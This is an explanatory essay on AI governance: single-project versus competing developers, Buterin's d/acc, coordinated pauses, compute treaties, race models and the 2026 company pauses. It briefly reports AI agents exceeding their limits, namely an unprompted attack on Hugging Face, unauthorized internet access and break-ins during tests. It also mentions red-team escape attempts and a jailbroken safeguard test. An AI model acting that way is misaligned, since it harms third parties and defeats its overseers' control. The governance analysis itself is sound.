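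Supporters of a single project raise a harder problem, which is that the winner of a race might dominate everyone else. Hadshar and Davidson propose outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its AI, and a duty to offer cheap access to models near the state of the art. They would also require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. Effective computation counts better algorithms as extra computation. They think measures like these could make the risk very low if governments carried them out well. But the argument from competitive survival works while rivals are close. Once one company pulls far ahead, supporters of that argument must rely on policies like these, which are the kind of rule they distrust inside a single project.

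Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain and favors decentralized technology, has raised the same doubt about his own side. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that if every company's AI grows exponentially, the ratio between them stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, a company that starts 10 percent ahead of another stays 10 percent ahead if both double every month. If each instead grows at a speed proportional to the square of its size (dx/dt = x²), then by the time the second company has grown tenfold, the first has grown a hundredfold and is 11 times as large. In Buterin's worst case, one company makes a sudden discovery, uses it to find every other improvement first, and takes over everything. He doubted that competitors would stay close to each other in such conditions.

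### Dependence on a benevolent monopoly

Some opponents would object to a single project even if its leaders behaved well. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Everyone outside a project with unrivaled AI would be in a similar position.

Critics have also compared such a project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even those who want to use it for good. The comparison is psychologically plausible, since people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can refuse to deal with them, and someone with enough power loses that restraint. Control of the project would also attract people who want power for its own sake. A project run by many governments would be better, but it would still need the support of citizens,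 who may not have time to give it if AI improves within months. A few competing companies would reduce the problem but not remove it, since they could collude. Someone may accept all this and still prefer a benevolent monopoly if the alternative were extinction because competing developers could not agree on safety.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin told Wiblin that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 percent. But he also feared that giving all power to one organization would create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape."

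Buterin (2025) proposes d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power instead of concentrating it. These aims support each other because people don't need a strong protector when defense is easy, but may accept a permanent one when attack is easy. As an example, he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. Clean indoor air already slows the virus, and pocket devices detect it in people's breath. It dies out without a government-ordered lockdown once 60 percent of people wear masks after an alert and stay home if they test positive.

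Buterin argues that "the center is often itself the source of risk." He cites Covid, which he thinks may have come from research that several governments funded, and the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence, and expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own military. Supporters of a national project have to answer this argument, because their project would probably work closely with the military.

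But Buterin also criticizes people who favor decentralization and neglect defense. If attack remains easier, he thinks, spreading AI widely leads either to catastrophe or to a ruler who gains power by offering protection. He would therefore accept legal liability for AI users and for the companies that develop and deploy AI. He also suggests liability for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give every hospital and data center a reason to improve its security.

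If that were not enough, Buterin would build a way to pause AI into the hardware. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorization, so any one of them could halt the chips by refusing. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The signatures would cover all devices or none, so no one could secretly exempt a military. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He thus combines a preference for decentralized development with a highly centralized pause mechanism, though no single government would control that mechanism.

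In *Balance of Power* (December 30, 2025), Buterin argues that competition now needs help. Large organizations gain more from their resources than small ones, so if one company has twice the resources of another, it may have 2.02 times as much a year later. In the past, the inefficiency of large organizations and the spread of ideas kept such gaps in check. But automation has made large organizations easier to coordinate, and companies can sell products whose workings customers cannot inspect. Buterin wants governments to make technology spread, for example by taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax for companies that share their technology. He accepts that spreading power this way raises the danger Bostrom described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and offers d/acc as the answer.

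### Resilience in place of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend similar policies but expect much less from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, whose effects spread gradually through the economy. They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They worry more about people and companies that use AI for their own ends, and about problems such as inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power.

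Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it occurs, with nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in that model can exploit all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a government relies on keeping weights secret, one leak can defeat its defenses. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers have the access needed to study them thoroughly. They therefore want several regulators as well as several developers.

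Many of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever AI becomes. They acknowledge that others, including more competition and open releases, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously for now, while preparing to change course. Governments could later merge or restrict companies but could not undo open releases.

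### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thinks the competing companies are already too powerful. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he criticized a policy that let Anthropic silently degrade its AI's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objected less to the decision than to the company's belief that it was entitled to make it. Outside criticism did correct the mistake, as supporters of distributed development would hope, but competition had also produced the policy.

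Konwinski writes that "safety is error correction", and points out that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He wants a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, where scientists from many institutions could work on the most advanced AI without joining a private laboratory. It would need frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He admits it would not match the largest companies' budgets, and hopes scarcity would push its researchers toward methods the companies overlook. But if the commons fell far behind, its scientists would depend on the companies for access to the models most in need of criticism.

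### Disagreement over open weights

These writers agree about the danger of one dominant developer but want different things in its place.

| Source | Preferred arrangement | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A few Western companies under regulation | Not part of the plan, though a dominant company might have to sell older weights to rivals |
| Buterin | Many developers, with priority for defensive technology | Favors open source, but expects the strongest models to be closed |
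| Narayanan and Kapoor | Many developers and several regulators | Support open releases, with caution |
| Konwinski | Private companies plus a well-funded research commons | Wants the frontier open, but not "openness at all costs" |

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. If a company discovers that a model it hosts can help people make a biological weapon, it can withdraw the model or block the requests. If it has published the weights, people can go on running their copies and can retrain them to remove safeguards. Even if the company noticed and admitted the mistake promptly, it might still have no way to stop them. People who want a few regulated companies can make this objection as forcefully as people who want one project.

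Supporters of open weights reply that people defending against attacks get the models too. Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), using the example of fuzzers, programs that find security flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing and could fix flaws before anyone exploited them. If governments kept capable models from the public, hospitals and small software companies might lose a useful defense while determined attackers trained their own models.

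They also doubt that restriction would gain much time. Countries could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and, like Schneier and Sanders, think open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Buterin estimates that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop within five years. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, rejects their premise but accepts that their policies may be right, because slowing defenders would be a worse mistake if AI is exceptionally powerful.

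The reply is stronger for software, which companies can repair quickly, than for biology. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against any attacker, with or without AI. But governments have to pay for those protections, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little so far. They also concede that attackers can adopt new technology faster than organizations do. A criminal can use a new model the day it is published, while a hospital may need a year to buy the tools, train its staff and replace old equipment. If AI spreads through the economy as slowly as they expect, defenders will therefore be at a disadvantage.

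A compromise would be to give defenders a model some months before publishing its weights. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time if governments did it well. The delay would inconvenience users of open models relatively little, and the developer could still withdraw the model during those months if testers found a serious problem. After publication, nobody could delete the files, but a pause like Buterin's could still stop the data centers that run the largest open models, though not models small enough to run on a laptop.

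## The case for several developers under a common limit

Buterin's chips would leave many developers in business and put one brake on all of them. Others have proposed similar plans without sharing his enthusiasm for decentralization, because they think the number of developers matters less than whether something can stop them all. In aviation, manufacturers and airlines already compete under regulators who can ground their planes. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, regulators around the world grounded the model in March 2019, so no airline had to worry that a rival would keep flying it.

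Supporters of a common limit agree with advocates of a single project that a developer can rarely stop alone without losing ground to rivals, and with advocates of many projects that a monopoly would be hard to criticize and harder to remove. The limit would mainly affect stopping, the third step in correcting a mistake, and would leave rivals in place to notice each other's faults. If ten competitors each independently have an 80 percent chance of halting, all ten will halt only about 11 percent of the time, while one equally reliable regulator over them would stop the work 80 percent of the time.

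Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and the others pause related work until they all meet agreed safety thresholds. Public pressure, an agreement among the companies, a single auditor who tests everybody's models, or the law could make them pause. In 2026 people have proposed schemes of all these strengths, but companies have so far carried out only weak ones.

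### Proposals from inside the companies

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reports, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter was not binding and, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The argument for it is that governments may need years to design a way to slow AI development, so they will be late if they start only when they need it.

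In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development (Amodei, 2026). He also pointed to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Under his plan, outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek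 an agreement with authoritarian ones. A company can admit evaluators on its own, and Anthropic promised to do so and OpenAI followed. But a common limit on speed needs government help even among willing companies, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages cooperation on safety, and that the problem is most serious for a coordinated pause.

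Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes the law Amodei had outlined by the end of November. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that independent testers found unsafe. Evaluators would have the access he had proposed in September. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

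The waiting period limits speed most directly. If every model must wait 90 days before it helps build the next, no company can go through more than about four generations a year, however fast its AI does research. A 60-day wait allows six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. That would allow 26 generations a year, which would hardly slow an intelligence explosion. The rule would slow companies little while a generation takes many months to build, and a lot once the cycle shortens, which is when people have most reason to want it. But it doesn't limit how much each generation improves. A company could take bigger steps, or spread one large improvement over many small updates and deny that any of them was a new model, so somebody with access to its records would have to judge what counts as one.

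### What has come of them

Embedded evaluators are furthest along, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. So competition makes verification harder even when a company has no safety problem to conceal. Mowshowitz also doubts that audits and risk reports will be effective, since a company could satisfy the rules without revealing much.

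The White House Accord of September 29 covers more companies. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The Accord also sets no ceiling on what a company may train or how fast, so even perfect compliance would not create a common limit.

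Trump called the Accord morally binding, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. Supporters of a limit can still use it as a start, because regulators could later give legal force to checks the companies already run. The Accord's text allows that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. It is doubtful, though, that governments want to do this. Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Romero also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

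Amodei invites that reply because he wants China's cooperation but also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from it, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The two aims are compatible, since the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms-control treaties with it. But those treaties left both sides with large arsenals, whereas a limit that froze an American lead would require China to accept second place. So far Washington and Beijing have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help them notice a problem but gives neither a way to stop the other.

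### Containment and incident reports

In an open letter on October 13, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, which would eventually be public. Developers would at first keep such models under independent oversight and air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from outside networks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report, the signatories think voluntary commitments are not enough, but they ask developers to adopt strict containment at once while governments work on formal oversight.

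These rules would limit where a model may run, without slowing anyone's training, but they could still make correction much easier. A company can delete or retrain a model that has never left a sealed laboratory, and a public registry would alert companies to each other's accidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and blames recent incidents mainly on poor engineering. The letter partly supports his view. It describes some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. Poor engineering is also a reason for common standards, though it is a weaker reason to slow down. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal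 with rogue AI.

### A ceiling on computation

The strictest common limit is a treaty that forbids training above a fixed amount of computation. Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed one, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a similar design to study how such a treaty should end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign, while some weaker countries stay out. Companies in the countries that sign could still compete below the limit with better data, algorithms and products.

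Developers under a common limit could go on making stronger models, because a fixed limit on computation restricts them less as algorithms improve. If they got three times as much from the same computation each year, to use an illustrative figure, then after five years they could train a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start, whether or not anyone had shown that such models were safe. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, as Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, and companies that had built data centers to suit the old limit would have reason to object to each reduction.

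### How a limit would end

Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None includes conditions under which its members would declare the purpose achieved and end the treaty. Their exit terms mainly cover a country that wants to leave early. A ban on biological weapons doesn't need such conditions, because its members don't hope to make the weapons again. But most people who want to limit AI development expect to allow more of it someday for its benefits, so they need to specify the conditions for doing so.

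An exit condition tests whether people can correct the limit itself. They might raise the limit while the danger remains, or keep it for decades after researchers have solved the problem, denying people medicines that AI could have helped discover. To avoid either error, someone has to notice that the facts have changed, persuade governments to admit it, and change the limit. Noticing is especially hard because nobody under the limit can study the models above it. Amodei thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, because testing the weak models of the time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, while today's models can teach researchers a great deal. If he is right, researchers working under a limit now would gather evidence about when to lift it, though much of that evidence would be misleading if stronger models go wrong in new ways.

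Finke grades seven exit conditions by whether they track the real risk, whether members can verify them, how much freedom they leave to states, and whether anything similar has worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
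| A member withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defenses improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body writes the condition | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Raising the limit when safety research and defenses improve would track the risk best, but the evidence of improvement can look stronger than it is. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people broke through all ten within five days. Officials who raised the limit after the first result would have been wrong, and might not have found out for some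 time. A condition based on incidents is easier to check, but an accident-free record with weak models is little evidence that strong ones are safe, and anyone who wanted the limit to stay could cause an accident on purpose.

Scher and colleagues make the creation of a global project one of the conditions for ending their agreement. Everyone outside the project would stay under the old ceiling, so a common limit might be a stage on the way to a single project, much as *A Narrow Path* would put a 20-year ban before its international laboratory. Inspectors can easily confirm that a project exists, but its existence doesn't show whether more powerful AI has become safe. The project would have to settle that question itself, though without rivals hurrying it. States may also hesitate to create an institution more powerful than any of them. If the treaty required a particular country to join,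 that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

Finke recommends that the treaty last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could leave sooner, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests, for example because a country outside the treaty built a data center large enough to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months.

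A treaty that lapses unless members agree to renew it makes it easier to end the limit too early than to keep it too long. Ending it too early is the worse error, because members may be unable to undo what follows, whereas they can raise a ceiling they have kept too long the next year. It might be safer to have the limit continue unless members voted to relax it, though a single government could then block the change and the limit might itself become locked in. Finke would leave governments a way out because they are less likely to join a treaty, or to obey it, without one. A middle course would be to keep the ceiling by default and let a large majority raise it a little at a time, as Popper's piecemeal reformer would, with a pause after each increase to see what happened.

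### The power to stop everyone

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, objects that the regulator would be the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Like David Sacks, he expected regulatory capture, but the danger goes beyond capture. An official who can stop any developer can create a monopoly by approving one company's models in a week and finding fault with everyone else's.

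Supporters of a limit can answer that the power to stop is less dangerous than the power to build. A corrupt regulator has no superintelligence to use against opponents, and if he delays everybody, a successor can let them resume. The limit can also be designed to restrict his discretion. Buterin's proposed signatures would authorize all the hardware or none of it, so nobody could use them to favor one company. But officials would hesitate to stop everyone because of one reckless developer. To stop only that developer, they would need rules about particular models. Applying those rules requires judgment, and a company can lobby whoever does the judging.

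Having several regulators would help correct mistakes. China's aviation authority grounded the 737 MAX two days before the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the plane and was among the last to act. Each authority could stop flights only in its own airspace, so a reluctant regulator could not keep the plane flying everywhere, and an overcautious one could do only local harm.

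Governments already have some of this power. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reports. A published threshold for every developer could leave less room for favoritism than case-by-case decisions, provided Congress replaced the older powers instead of adding to them.

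### A limit without enforcement

The opposite objection is that a limit nobody enforces is only a promise. The White House Accord is one example, and a promise about public releases could even do harm. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Companies could then use their strongest models to build stronger ones while outsiders saw less of what those models could do.

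A promise to limit development is worth more if others can check it. Anthropic has said it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. That offer depends more on inspection than on enforcement, because the others can resume if they find that one company has cheated. But such a limit lasts only until one important developer wants to leave. Past treaties also give reason to doubt that inspection will be adequate. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections, and ran a huge secret weapons program, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Large training runs are harder to hide than laboratories that grow bacteria, because they need data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. That advantage will shrink as developers learn to do more with less computation.

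Stronger enforcement would have to work without the cheater's consent. Some researchers propose that signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke does not assume such a system will exist, and expects members to comply mainly to protect their reputations. That may not be enough once a government believes breaking the treaty would give it a decisive lead. A withheld key would be much harder to ignore than a loss of reputation, but a government could also threaten to withhold its key to get concessions on trade or territory. If the keys worked like Buterin's signatures, a government that carried out the threat would shut down its own AI too.

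## Whether competing developers can stop in time

Until governments hold keys like these, each frontier developer decides for itself when to stop. Supporters of a single project expect competition to make developers stop too late or not at all. Formal models show the conditions under which that would happen, and the pauses companies made in 2026 are the first real evidence on whether it does.

### How a race trades safety for speed

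*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

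Suppose n teams all choose safety level s, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, where e is the enmity between teams, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A high µ, which means that skill matters more than cutting corners, raises it.

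With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. This is a formal version of the argument that a lead makes caution possible. Extra teams increase the danger because they shrink the average gap between first and second place.

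Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Under those conditions only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is more likely to beat one rival than four.

In the model of competing developers, teams are safest when nobody knows who is ahead. This complicates the case for having outside evaluators publish what every company's AI models can do. Evaluators could avoid part of the problem by confirming that a company has paused without revealing how close it was to its next model.

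Of Armstrong and colleagues' recommendations, encouraging teams to merge most directly favors a single project. But their assumptions partly guarantee that a single team will look safer. In their model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because precautions only slow it down and complete safety always works. Real monopolists misjudge risks. The model also has only one race and one winner, so no team can see a small accident, learn from it and slow down. It has no customers, employees or regulators to push a team toward caution. It also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to people outside the race, who would bear most of it. That last omission makes the model understate the danger of competition, while the others mostly make it overstate the danger.

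### Two firms and a penalty

A simpler example shows why a firm might race even if it would prefer that everyone paused. Two firms each choose whether to pause or race, and the numbers represent how much each firm values the result.

| | Firm B pauses | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

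If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused.

If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that races, racing alone is worth 2, less than the 3 from pausing, and racing against a racing rival is worth −1, less than the 0 from pausing. Pausing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough here, provided the regulator always catches offenders. If it catches only half of them, a penalty of 2 lowers a racing firm's payoff by 1 on average, which leaves the firm indifferent between racing and pausing. A regulator that often misses offenders therefore needs much harsher penalties.

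Two firms might pause without a regulator if each expected the other to make the same choice. If B makes the same choice as A with probability q, A gets 3q on average by pausing and 4 − 3q by racing, so pausing is better when q is above two-thirds. Pausing this way is harder with many firms, because one firm that refuses can spoil the pause.

### How much winning is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the same four payoffs to describe two countries, though they warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. They think the 4 for racing alone is too high, because the winner may not gain the decisive strategic advantage that people who favor racing expect. Bostrom used that term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. AI may improve in many small steps, none of which gives the leader control over a rival one step behind.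 A country might need to be 15 steps ahead to gain that control, and catching up is often easier than leading, since rivals can train their own models on the leader's answers.

Rivals can also steal the leader's weights. On a five-level scale of security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3, and only the top level would reliably stop the most determined states. A country that expects to lose might sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centers. An intelligence explosion could give the leader a big enough lead, but the faster it went, the more likely the leader would be to lose control of its AI, in which case no developer would win.

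The paper therefore cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the narrow sense that racing now equals pausing if the rival pauses. Racing still beats pausing if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will pause should race. If the rival tends to copy, however, the probability of copying needed to justify a pause falls from 67 to 60 percent. If catastrophic risk cut the value of racing alone to 2, even a country that could not influence its rival should pause when it thought the rival more likely than not to pause. The paper hints at something like this when it says a catastrophe such as human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory.

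Their argument applies better to countries than to companies. A company doesn't need world domination to profit from being first, because customers and investors reward even a small lead. But another of their points holds for both. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behavior, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

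### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve, and dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what rivals did. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues follows a similar rule, in which its caution depends on the size of its lead. Yet from that summer on, companies held back their own work several times.

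OpenAI paused first, partly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI also paused because it had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that its own rules call "Critical". OpenAI wrote in August that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

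OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a model accessed the internet without authorization. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments and repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. It also barred internet access for frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI described the restart publicly in late October, about three weeks later. A rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did might therefore have stayed paused after OpenAI had resumed training.

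Three days before the restart, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in mid-September while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

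Anthropic first held back work after its models broke into three organizations during security tests. Its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its second delay, the longest so far, moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are still inadequate then. Meanwhile, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, while small-scale research continues. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

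| Company and date | Trigger | What it held back | Length | Did rivals slow too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | Training of models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until August 28 | Anthropic paused some work, after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Break-ins during tests | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI had paused, for its own reasons |
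| Meta, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | No length announced | No joint delay |
| OpenAI, September 20 | A model's unauthorized internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | No matching pause announced |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | No matching delay announced |
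| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pre-training of its next model; general release of frontier models | At least six weeks for pre-training | No matching delay announced by early December |

The August dates come close to a joint slowdown, but OpenAI and Anthropic were each dealing with their own accidents. Scripps News notes that Anthropic continued to release models after the September pause. But a release is weak evidence of how fast a company is training its next model, and a competitor can slow down without announcing it. It is too early to know whether anyone will follow Anthropic's November delay.

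Amodei expects good practices to spread through a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that require little sacrifice, but a company that pauses loses some of its lead, which benefits the companies that don't. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic competes to build superintelligence so that others will follow its example on safety, and that this encourages them to compete harder. Amodei partly agrees, accepting that a leading company speeds up the field.

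### Why companies paused, and for how long they could

In the two-firm example, neither firm should ever pause alone, so the real pauses need an explanation. One reason to pause is that an accident hurts a company that races, even if no regulator penalizes racing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune, and another break-in during training would have made matters worse. Some of the repairs also help the company. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, and a company's weights are its most valuable property.

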